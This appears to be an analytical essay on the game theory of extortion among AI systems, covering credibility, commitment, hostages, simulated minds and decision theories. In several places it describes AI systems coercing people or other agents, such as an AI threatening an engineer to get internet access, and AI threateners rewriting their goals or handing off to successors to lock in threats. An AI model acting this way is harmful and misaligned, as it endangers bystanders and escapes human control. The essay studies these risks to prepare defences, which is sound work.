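A threat can be believable even if carrying it out would also hurt the one who made it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common argument that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out. In his simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, a war would be terrible for both sides. But if Soviet ships ran the American blockade, the United States would lose more by backing down than by fighting, so the Soviet Union has reason to believe the American threat to fight. But Alice would rather drop the matter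 than press her button, so her threat wasn't very believable to begin with, and increasing the harm to her makes it less believable.

Even if a threatener doesn't mind the harm, other powerful agents may. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that sharing values with powerful agents protects a victim more than having many agents share its exact values. A threatener might therefore target an archive that only one system cares about instead of the hospital. This gives agents that care about patients a reason to persuade others to care about them too, but doing so could backfire, because each agent they persuade is another potential victim of threats against patients.

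### Hidden and misread values

A victim that conceals its values can change the target, though not always to something harmless. With two possible victims, the threatener still did better by gambling on the hospital than by threatening the drones. Now suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of victim. Each would pay 50 to protect one thing the others care little about, and 6 to protect the drones. Guessing that one thing works one time in ten and brings in 5 on average, so threatening the drones is better. With eight or fewer kinds, the gamble would be better.

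If a victim conceals what it most disvalues, and enough kinds of victim seem plausible to the threatener, the threatener tends to target things that almost every agent needs, such as money or computing power. Concealment therefore helps a victim whose worst outcome is unusual, but does little for one whose worst outcome is losing those common necessities.

The risk of misreading a victim also affects how large a threat to make. Schelling notes that a threat may fail because the victim is one of a few who would rather suffer the punishment than comply. The more likely this is, the more a threatener stands to lose by threatening something that is burdensome to carry out.

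A victim could also pretend to dread something harmless, at least until a threatener found a way to test the claim. Giving the victim a real extra goal, known as a surrogate goal, is a way to redirect threats toward that goal without lying.

### Laws and coalitions against extortion

Bob's counterthreat costs Alice nothing unless she presses her button, but a law against extortion can punish her just for making the threat. Suppose that threatening Bob gives her a one-in-four chance of a $3,000 fine, whether or not he pays. That costs her $750 on average, so the threat is now worth making only if the chance that he will pay the $1,000 is better than five in six. If the chance of a fine were one in two, it would cost her $1,500 on average, and demanding $1,000 would make no sense even if Bob were sure to pay.

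A fixed penalty deters small demands more than large ones. With a one-in-four chance of the fine, a $4,000 demand is worth making if Bob has a 28% chance of paying, although he is also less likely to pay that much. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the same concern in a footnote, saying that if threats are expensive to make, there may be fewer of them but they may be larger. A penalty that increased with the demand would be a better deterrent.

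*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* says that the criminal law works reasonably well against extortion, given how risk-averse most people are. Where there is no court, potential victims can agree to punish anyone who threatens one of them. Suppose Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten didn't cooperate, she could threaten them one at a time. If they all retaliated together, she would have less to gain from each person and as much to fear as before. She could threaten all ten at once, but then each would be tempted to refuse and hope that the others paid. *Factors of extortion scenarios* presents the benefit of splitting up in this way as uncertain, and says that joining together might work better.

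The threats a coalition prevents depend on what its members object to. If they object only to harming patients, they won't defend the record-keeping system's archive, so a threatener can target that instead. Those that object to extortion as such will defend unusual values too, but they may tolerate retaliatory threats that do just as much harm.

Most agents would gain from a general ban, but each would prefer that others enforce it, and an agent that expected only to make threats would have no reason to join.

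### Victims with nothing to give

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a case in which Bob has a PhD but no money, and Alice has a button that would cancel the degree and erase his memory of it. Bob might dread this more than losing $10,000, but he has nothing Alice wants, so she has no reason to threaten him.

Few victims are in this position, because obedience can be as useful as money. In a fictional case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI system threatens to kill an engineer unless he connects it to the internet. The AI system wants his access, so his savings don't matter. An agent making a deterrent threat needs even less, since its victim only has to refrain from acting. Victims may be safer if they can pretend to comply while secretly sabotaging what the threatener wants, because the threatener then can't be sure of getting anything.

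### Whether the limits would hold for AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Several of the limits above could weaken if AI systems had very different values and could do harm with little loss to themselves and escape punishment. In Schelling's formula, for instance, if *c* is zero, the threatener loses nothing when a threat fails, so it has no reason to limit the size of its threats. Potential victims would still be safer if they concealed their values or had nothing to give.

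The best established of these conditions is that the harm is cheap to inflict, but it is established only for fairly modest harms. If 30% of victims pay, a ransomware gang profits as long as each failed attempt costs it less than about 43% of the ransom. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) forecasts that coercion could become even cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if AI systems get better at cyberattacks and defenses don't keep up.

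The ability to do harm isn't enough to make threats work. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* expected language models to make little difference to whether victims pay. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for harming one another and found that coercion changed decisions less than persuasion or deception did. If attacks became easier, counterthreats would too, so threateners would gain most if only they could attack easily. The idea that an AI system could easily bring about the outcomes altruistic agents dread most is conjecture.

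The evidence for a gap in the law is stronger than the evidence that AI systems would escape punishment altogether. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the accountability of AI agents for harm as underdeveloped, and the problem as especially acute when humans exercise little or no oversight. But an AI system that no court could punish might still fear retaliation from other AI systems, or the loss of future trade with them. Baumann's explanation of why criminal law works depends on people being risk-averse, and nobody knows how risk-averse such AI systems would be.

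Large differences in values between AI systems are also conjecture. AI agents working for different people already pursue different objectives, but two assistants haggling for different customers could both regard a blackout at a hospital as a disaster. Developers also build many AI systems from the same models, which may leave them with similar values. On the other hand, *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* suggests that unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, may be more likely than aligned ones to try extortion, and that people may have less influence over how unaligned systems behave. In that case, improving how aligned systems respond to threats would matter more than discouraging the threateners.

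## Humans as hostages in disputes between AI systems

When a threatener demands something from the patient-care system and threatens to cut the hospital's power, the system decides whether to comply, but the patients suffer if the bargaining fails. The patients are hostages, meaning third parties whom the threatener endangers because the system cares what happens to them.

The patients can't pay, refuse or make a counteroffer, and they may never learn of the threat. Their interests affect the outcome only through *h*, the disvalue that the system puts on harm to them. Suppose the threatener demands 40 and there is a 10% chance that it would follow through if refused. If *h* is 500, refusing has an expected disvalue of 50, so the system pays. If its developers had set *h* at 300, the expected disvalue would be only 30 and the system would refuse. The patients would then run a 10% risk of a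 power cut, even if they would gladly have paid the 40 themselves.

### Baumann's case

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mainly proposes a way to redirect threats toward something harmless, but one of its examples shows how people could become hostages. In his example, an AI system controls important financial or economic resources, which gives other AI systems a reason to extort it. It has also learned what people want, perhaps through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behavior. The strongest threat against it might then be to do whatever most effectively violates human preferences, "such as killing people", if the threatener can do that.

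The example works only if the threatened system both controls resources and cares about people. A system that cared only about its financial returns would have no reason to pay for anyone's safety, and one that controlled nothing could offer a threatener only its obedience. AI agents already control some resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that groups of them trade assets worth millions of dollars, although such groups are still fairly rare. But trading doesn't require a broad model of human preferences, and a system could have such a model without acting on it.

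Even without access to the system, a threatener could find its weak point by studying the same people with the same technique, or by assuming that they don't want to die. A system that protects people therefore can't gain much by hiding its values.

Baumann also points out that a threatener acts on its beliefs about the victim's goals, which may be wrong. Suppose a company advertises its trading system as devoted to human welfare, when the system actually maximizes returns. If a threatener believes the advertising, it may endanger people to pressure the system, even though the system places no value on their welfare.

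### Who is in danger and who decides

People can be in danger from such threats in four different ways, which differ in who has to decide whether to comply:

| Who is in danger | Who decides | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's principal | The agent, or the principal if the agent asks | Publish a client's medical records unless the client's agent approves a payment |
| Bystanders the agent cares about | The agent | Cut a hospital's power unless an investment agent hands over money |
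| People who hold what the threatener wants | Those people or their government | Attack a city unless its government gives up the means of shutting the threatener down |
| Minds created for the purpose | An agent that cares about such minds | Make simulated people suffer unless the agent gives up some computing time |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey led by Lewis Hammond, describes two ways of coercing people who rely on AI agents. A threatener can target the people directly, for instance by threatening to reveal private information that AI surveillance tools have extracted. It can also target the systems that act for them, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources or what it can do. The survey calls for designing AI systems so that they don't use such tactics and aren't susceptible to them.

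The survey lists coercion as a form of conflict, and defines conflict as any outcome where one party could be made better off without making another worse off. This definition fits a threat that someone carries out, but it fits successful extortion less well, because when Bob pays Alice $1,000 the money only changes hands. The survey also notes that aligning agents with their principals won't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. An agent that extorts people may be doing what its principal wants.

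The survey's passage on coercion relies on theory, including Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail, and on research into cyberattacks. It cites no case of one AI system coercing another. Experiments in which AI agents threatened a named person are more direct evidence that agents can make such threats.

When a threat targets an agent's principal, the agent can often consult the principal, who can also set a limit on payments in advance. The principal bears both the harm and the cost of preventing it, whereas a threat against bystanders harms them but leaves the principal to pay for their protection. An investment agent that pays 40 to protect a hospital is spending its clients' money on strangers, and the clients may prefer an agent that ignores such threats. If competition for clients favored agents that cared less about bystanders, threateners would have less reason to take bystanders hostage,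 but bystanders would also lose any protection those agents had given them.

People who hold what the threatener wants can be in danger even if no AI system cares about them, like the engineer whose internet access an AI system wanted. Making AI systems indifferent to people would not protect them. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people at war with AI systems would also lack a protection that has limited wars between humans. In a human war, each side can spare the other's civilians in the hope that the other will do the same. In 1962, Robert McNamara, then the American defense secretary, gave this as a reason to target an enemy's forces rather than its cities. But any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be "no AI civilians, and no AI hostages". Data centers may also be in cities, so an attack on the AI systems could kill the people it was meant to protect.

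Goldstein considers a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing a price list for acts of war. People could match each city with a cluster of computers that they would destroy if AI systems attacked the city. This would deter only AI systems that valued the computers enough. A dispute over an off-switch might be especially hard to settle, because giving up the switch would leave people weaker in every later dispute. Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power, since much stronger ones would have little need to bargain.

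The same imbalance can arise between two AI systems. A system that protects a city could lose it, while its opponent may risk only hardware it can replace and software it can copy.

### Minds created as hostages

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* suggested that a threatener unable to reach any existing person might create people to threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already discussed the mistreatment of minds inside an AI system, which he called "mind crime", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI system that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then destroys them. The summary also lists blackmail as a reason to simulate creatures that matter morally.

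Such hostages could be easy to produce in large numbers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, and that a mind's subjective time is proportional to its speed. If so, a threatener that could run 1,000 copies of a mind at 100 times human speed could threaten about 270 years of misery for each day of computing. It could do this secretly on a computer that nobody else could inspect. Bostrom and Shulman also expect significant consciousness to require significant computation, so the computation needed wouldn't be negligible. They offer all these propositions very tentatively, and whether a computer can be conscious at all remains in dispute.

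A threat to harm simulated people works only on a victim that cares about them. A system that protected only its users, or only biological humans, would have no reason to give in. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A system that accepted this principle would avoid a serious moral mistake if the principle is right, but it would also give threateners a reason to create simulated people.

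The victim would also have to believe that the minds existed and could suffer. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a contented digital actor could play a character in pain, and that some systems might mimic suffering without being conscious. If the victim can't tell the difference, the threatener doesn't need to make anyone suffer. They also imagine a digital inspector that could search a private computer, report any crimes and then discard its memories of the search. It could expose a hidden prison, but a threatener might also use the inspector to prove that the hostages were real.

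A threatener could instead steal a copy of an existing digital person, which Bostrom and Shulman compare to kidnapping. The original would be unharmed, but might still very much want the copy released.

Simulations could even pressure someone who cares about nobody else. *Superintelligence 12* mentions that an AI system might use them to create "indexical uncertainty", uncertainty about who or where one is. Suppose a threatener runs nine copies of a person, with the same memories and surroundings as the original, and will punish any copy that refuses its demand. Someone who can't tell whether they are the original might put the chance of being a copy at nine in ten, and comply out of self-interest.

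### The argument that alignment makes people targets

The possibility of taking hostages leads to an uncomfortable argument about AI systems that care about people:

1. The more disvalue a victim puts on a harm, the more a threatener can demand by threatening it.
2. The more an AI system cares about people, the more disvalue it puts on harm to them.
3. Threateners can discover, or will assume, that the system cares about people.
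4. Some threateners can harm people at little cost to themselves.
5. The system will give something up to prevent the harm.

Therefore, making an AI system care more about people makes people better hostages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme version of this argument in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He argues that if an AI system's goals match human values completely but the system isn't immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is whatever people would find worst. He uses "hyperexistential" for risks of an outcome even worse than everyone dying quickly.

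The conclusion is about what a threatener can gain, not how often people get hurt. A system that cares enough about the hostages may meet the demand, losing resources but keeping the hostages safe for now. They are in more danger if the threatener overestimates how much the system cares, or if the system cares but refuses.

A system that cares about people also defends them. The patient-care system's generator cut the risk of a power failure by six percentage points, and an indifferent system would have had no reason to buy it. If the system's concern for patients attracts threats, the patients are still better off unless the threats add more than six points to the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone threatens the hospital, the system refuses the demand half the time, and the threatener carries out the threat after one in ten refusals. The threats then add only 1.5 points.

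But that comparison treats all power cuts as equally bad, and a threatener has reason to choose an especially bad one. If a deliberate power cut were ten times as bad as an accidental one, an extra 0.6 points would cancel the generator's benefit, and the patients would be worse off under the same figures.

A system that is indifferent to people gives threateners no reason to take them hostage, but it may harm them itself if they are in its way. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful AI system would kill everyone if it pursued most simple goals, and that far fewer goals would lead to an outcome worse than death. The case for indifference therefore requires giving great weight to unlikely outcomes worse than extinction.

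Yudkowsky suggests that early AI systems carry out limited tasks and contain no description of what people consider worse than death. If such a system learned from examples labeled by humans, the humans could label death and everything worse simply as "bad". Suppose a system with complete human values gave someone's death a disvalue of 1,000 and their prolonged torture a disvalue of 100,000. If a threatener had a 10% chance of following through, it could demand up to 100 by threatening death and up to 10,000 by threatening torture. If the system instead used the single label and gave both a disvalue of 1,000, the threatener could demand at most 100 with either threat. It would have no special reason to threaten torture, but it could still threaten to kill people.

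One reader of the Arbital article found it hard to see how a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since value is mostly relative. Another objected that such a system would have no preference between a catastrophe and something much worse. It would also have no reason to steer a threatener away from torture and toward a quick killing.

Finally, a system can care about people and still refuse to pay for their safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives but save more through the reputation it builds. Suppose that paying 40 to protect the hospital would attract two more demands for 40, which the system would also pay, and that refusing would attract none. Paying would then cost 120 in total, compared with an expected loss of 50 from refusing, so even a system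 devoted entirely to patients would refuse. The patients in this hospital would still face a 10% risk of a power cut for the sake of patients elsewhere, and the refusal would discourage later threats only if threateners noticed it and expected the system to keep refusing. The argument about hostages is therefore a good reason to prepare caring systems for threats, though it does little to justify building indifferent ones.

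### When many agents care about the same people

A threat against one person can put pressure on many agents. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family.

Suppose that several AI systems each give a power cut at the hospital a disvalue of 500, and that the threatener will drop its threat if any one of them pays 40. A single system would pay, because refusing has an expected cost of 50. If there are two, each would prefer that the other paid, a situation that game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If they can't communicate and nothing marks one of them out as the one to pay, each has to choose at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between paying and refusing. Paying costs 40 and refusing costs 50 if nobody else pays, so the systems are indifferent when there is an 80% chance that nobody else will:

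| Systems protecting the hospital | Chance that each one refuses | Chance that nobody pays | Threatener's average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 78% | 10 |

The more protectors the hospital has, the less likely it is that one of them will pay to save it once someone has threatened it. But a threatener that expects this has less to gain, so it is less likely to make the threat. Copies of a single AI model might behave differently, because if they all reason the same way and know it, none can expect another to pay while it refuses.

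The threatener could instead demand a payment from every system and treat a single refusal as a refusal by all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a system may then pay and still see the threat carried out because another system refused. If there are ten systems and each is 95% likely to pay, the chance that the other nine will all pay is only 63%, so each system should pay at most about 32 instead of 50.

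If the threatener needs only one system to give in, it can ignore nine that always refuse and make its demand to the tenth. But if it needs every system to give in, a single one with a firm reputation for refusing makes the threat pointless.

The systems could also cooperate, but that might increase what the threatener can demand. Ten systems that would each pay 50 could together pay 500 to protect the same hospital. But cooperation would help them punish the threatener or share the cost of defenses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that the agents most vulnerable to extortion will contribute the most to measures against it, because they have the most to gain. When the threats are against people, these agents would tend to be the AI systems that care most about people, and the other systems could leave much of the work to them.

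## How threats become credible, and whether refusing them works

The expected harm from refusing a threat is *q* × *h*, so even a terrible threat has no force if the victim is sure that the threatener won't carry it out. Bob has some reason to be sure, because once he has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If Bob expects her to do what is best for her at that point, *q* is zero and he should refuse. If Alice expects him to reason like this, she has no reason to make the threat.

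Game theorists reach the same answer with a test called subgame perfection. A pair of strategies passes if neither side could do better by changing its own strategy from any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Alice's plan to press the button fails because, once Bob has refused, she would do better by not pressing it. Clifton notes that, by this standard, rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats, because nobody would believe them.

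People often behave differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about the money would accept a single dollar, but people typically reject splits they find unfair. Rejecting a split is like pressing Alice's button, since it hurts both players and comes too late to change the offer. Clifton suggests that AI systems might do the same if humans help make their decisions, or if training alongside other agents gives them similar habits.

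### Ellsberg's four techniques

Ellsberg thought this implausibility was built into threats and described four main ways to overcome it. The most direct is for the threatener to bind itself irrevocably. For example, Alice could connect her button to a timer she can't stop, which presses it at noon unless $1,000 has arrived.

She could also put up a forfeit by depositing $600 with a third party, who keeps it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Backing down would then leave her with $9,400 and pressing would leave her with $9,500, so Bob should expect her to press. Any forfeit above $500 is enough, and she gets it back if he pays.

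Alternatively, Alice could leave Bob unsure whether pressing the button would be rational for her. He may not know what she would lose by pressing it, or whether she wants to show other victims that she carries out her threats. He may then pay even if he thinks she probably won't press it.

The last technique is to appear irrational or, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, to be irrational. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a caller who demands $10 from a householder and threatens to stab himself if refused. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A vengeful temper can help a threatener in the same way, but AI systems may find it harder to display one because, as Clifton points out, they lack the credible signs of anger that evolution gave people.

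*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a threatener can carry out part of the threat to show that the threat is serious, for instance by destroying $500 of Bob's savings. This won't work if the harm can happen only long after the dispute is over.

### Schelling on commitment

Schelling's main idea was that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own choices. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw people using the tactic all the time.

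His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

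The seller has to know about the bet, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The third party also has to hold the buyer to it. Schelling observes that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, since otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Bob could likewise pay whoever holds Alice's $600 to release her. To prevent this, the buyer could bet with so many people that reaching them all would cost too much. Schelling also imagines institutions that would take the other side of such deals and whose success would depend on never renegotiating.

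A negotiator can also rely on instructions that he has no power to change. If a company's directors authorize an agent to pay $16,000 and won't meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with him. Reputation works similarly. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more credible than a private driver's, because other claimants will notice if the company backs down.

Being unable to receive messages can also help a bargainer. If two sides bargain by letter, one side's commitment can't deter an opponent who is known to be unable to receive mail. But both sides may then commit to incompatible positions before either learns what the other has done.

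Victims can use the same tactics. A government that announces it never pays ransoms would lose credibility if it later paid one, which gives a threatener more reason to believe that the government will refuse.

### What may change with AI systems

Clifton expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. A person who resolves to press a button can always change her mind, but an AI system in Alice's position could rewrite its own goals so that it disvalued dropping a refused threat more than losing $500. It would then want to press the button after a refusal.

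Alice could also build a successor with fixed instructions, hand it the button and delete itself. This would be an extreme version of sending a negotiator who can't change his orders. Bob would have to be able to check that the change had happened and that Alice hadn't kept a copy of the old system that could reverse it.

AI agents could also use smart contracts, blockchain programs that pay out money automatically when certain conditions are met. If a smart contract held Alice's $600 and nobody could cancel it, Bob would have no third party to bribe. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, warn that such contracts can make extortion easier. In their own scheme, the threatener threatens to reward somebody else. For example, it might demand $1,000 from a shopkeeper and threaten to pay his rival $600 to cut prices if he refuses. If cutting prices would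 cost the rival $500 and the shopkeeper $5,000, the rival would accept the money, so the shopkeeper would have reason to pay. The threatener has no reason to spend the $600 once the shopkeeper has refused, so this threat needs a binding commitment as much as Alice's does.

Human law restricts some commitments of this kind. In Clifton's example, a threatener typically can't ask publicly to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. It isn't clear what would restrict AI systems in the same way.

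Making AI systems easier to inspect could help prevent threats or make them more likely. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But the rival has more reason to build one if others will be able to see it. Clifton also asks whether AI systems that are becoming harder to understand would hurry to make commitments while others can still verify them.

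### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an extreme case of transparency in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose that in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players could submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. They would then get 3 each, and a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1.

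CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds proof that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. DupocBot's code guarantees that it will cooperate if it finds a proof of cooperation, so such a proof exists.

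Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory with computer-checked proofs and extended it to programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

Transparency helps less against threats than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob submit programs that can read each other's code. In one program equilibrium, Alice's program makes the threat and presses the button if Bob's program is written to refuse, and Bob's program pays. Bob would lose everything if he switched to a program that refused. In another, Bob's program always refuses and Alice's makes no threat. If she switched to a program that threatened him and followed through, she would end up with $9,500 instead of $10,000. Both outcomes are stable, and readable code doesn't determine which one occurs. In the prisoner's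 dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but Alice and Bob prefer different equilibria.

Language models can often predict what simple strategic programs will do without constructing formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes using this ability as a practical substitute for proofs. Newer models may do better, but even a small error rate matters if a threatener mistakes a victim who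 will refuse for one who will give in.

An AI system's behavior comes from its neural network, which is much harder to read than a short program. The system could let a short program decide for it, but the other side would still have to verify that the program controls what the machine does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. One robot's code may output "cooperate", but that doesn't prove that its arm will press the right button. Bob could read every line of Alice's program without learning that she had disconnected the button or was running another program. Alice would have similar trouble verifying that Bob's program would always refuse threats if he could override it after seeing hers. Clifton suggests that physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, might help with this verification.

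### Whether refusal works

If Alice is sure that Bob will refuse, she can only lose money by threatening him. But if Bob is sure that she will press the button after a refusal, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. So each wants to convince the other that they won't change their mind.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the victim might foresee the harm and comply. The article finds no obvious solution and leaves open whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or victims.

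If only one side predicts well, the other may have the advantage. Suppose an AI system can predict a person perfectly, but she can't predict what it will do. If she firmly decides never to give in, the system can foresee this and has no reason to threaten her. The system's own firm decision to carry out every threat would put no pressure on her, because she can't see it. She would have the same advantage if she were the one making threats. But she has to be capable of a firm decision, because a perfect predictor would also know if she was going to give in under pressure. The system could also avoid its disadvantage by committing itself before predicting what she would do.

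Other agents' reactions can matter more than the victim's own resolve. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers a threatener with twenty targets. It may punish one that is known never to pay, because the punishment will frighten the other nineteen. If Alice faced twenty people like Bob, pressing the button on the first would cost her $500. If that made each of the others just three percentage points more likely to pay $1,000, she would gain $570 on average. The article distinguishes four cases:

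| | One victim | Many victims |
|---|---|---|
| **One threatener** | No general rule; much depends on the individuals | Refusal is risky, because punishing one victim frightens the rest |
| **Many threateners** | Refusal works well, because paying would attract more threats | Several stable patterns are possible |

The lower left cell describes a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The upper right is more like a protection racket. *Blackmail, continued* gives another example: American prosecutors who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to get them to plead guilty to lesser charges. For this to work, prosecutors occasionally have to try someone who turned down the deal and obtain such a sentence. A defendant's refusal therefore doesn't stop the practice, and may even help it if other defendants keep accepting deals.

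A refuser's risk depends on whether the other victims can be frightened into giving in. If all twenty victims were copies of one AI system that Alice knew would always refuse, ruining one would not change what the rest did.

### Three decision theories

Whether an agent should give in also depends on how it judges its options, which is the subject of decision theory.

- Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act can't influence.
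- Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it.
- Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its own situation.

Bob can't undo Alice's threat by the time he has to decide, so a causal Bob will give in if he finds the threat credible enough. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a causal Alice would be a weak threatener, because she would see no benefit in pressing the button after a refusal. Bob might ignore her unless she had installed a timer beforehand.

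An evidential Bob also considers what his choice reveals. The article argues that he should refuse if his refusal is linked closely enough to Alice's prediction of it, because threateners avoid victims they expect to refuse. But once the threat has arrived, refusing can't be evidence that Alice left him alone. It can only be evidence about other things, such as whether he will face more threats or what similar agents will do.

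An updateless Bob avoids this difficulty by judging the policy as a whole, including the occasions when nobody threatens him. Suppose Alice predicts whether he will pay, and threatens him only if she expects him to. His average losses are then:

| Accuracy of Alice's prediction | Bob always pays | Bob always refuses, and she always presses | Bob always refuses, and she presses one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
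| 60% | $600 | $4,000 | $800 |
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 | $400 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 | $100 |

In general, refusing is the better policy if Alice's accuracy is above *qh* / (*qh* + *d*). If she always presses the button after a refusal, this threshold is about 91%. If her accuracy is 95%, an updateless Bob refuses, even though she will misjudge him one time in twenty, and he will then knowingly lose $10,000 by refusing.

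Refusing works only if Alice's decision to threaten depends on what she expects Bob to do. If she threatened everyone and always followed through, refusing wouldn't deter her, and an updateless Bob would give in. Alice would therefore like to be that kind of threatener, or to convince Bob that she is. Bob in turn might adopt a policy of ignoring any evidence that makes her threat more credible. Both can use updateless reasoning, so it doesn't settle who gives in.

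It may also give an agent a reason not to make threats. An agent that doesn't yet know its role might think it is equally likely to be Alice or Bob. If Alice presses the button after one in ten threats and Bob pays after the other nine, each pair loses an average of $1,050. An agent whose choice is strongly linked to the choices of others in both roles would therefore prefer a policy of never threatening. A causal Alice who knows she has the button doesn't have this reason to avoid threats.

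### Paying some of the time

A victim doesn't have to choose between always giving in and always refusing. In the ultimatum game, suppose the players have $10 to split and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Arbital's article *ultimatum game* points out that a responder known to accept anything will get very little. But a responder who rejects everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair.

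Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers some of the time. If the proposer wants to keep $6 and offer $4, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer's average is then just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, so demanding more than $5 doesn't pay. The same rule covers larger demands:

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, just under |
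|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | $2 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The responder can lower the chance of accepting slightly more for worse offers, so that the proposer loses a little by being greedier. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes the aim as removing the incentive for unfair offers rather than retaliating, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

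A proposer can protect itself in the same way against a responder who won't take less than $9. According to *ultimatum game*, it could offer $5, or it could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The random offer would give the responder an average of $4.50, less than the $5 it would get by accepting an even split.

Under the rule, Bob must pay so rarely that Alice expects to gain nothing by threatening him. If she always presses the button when he refuses, he can pay just under one time in three. He then loses an average of about $7,000 per threat, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses. But if pressing the button cost her only $50, he could pay less than 5% of the time, and if it cost her nothing, he could never pay. The rule therefore helps victims least when harm is cheap to inflict.

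The main objection is that the players have to agree on what is fair. If the proposer honestly believes that she deserves $6 because she did more of the work, both players will get nothing about one time in six, and their average total will fall from $10 to $8.33. The Arbital article acknowledges that its notion of fairness seems arbitrary so far. That notion may still work as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. For threats, fairness depends on the default. Bob thinks it is fair for Alice to get nothing, but she might sincerely believe that he owes her the $1,000.

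The rule also depends on commitment. A responder gains nothing by rejecting $4 once it has been offered, so the proposer must have some reason to believe that the responder will sometimes reject it.

### The ROSE value

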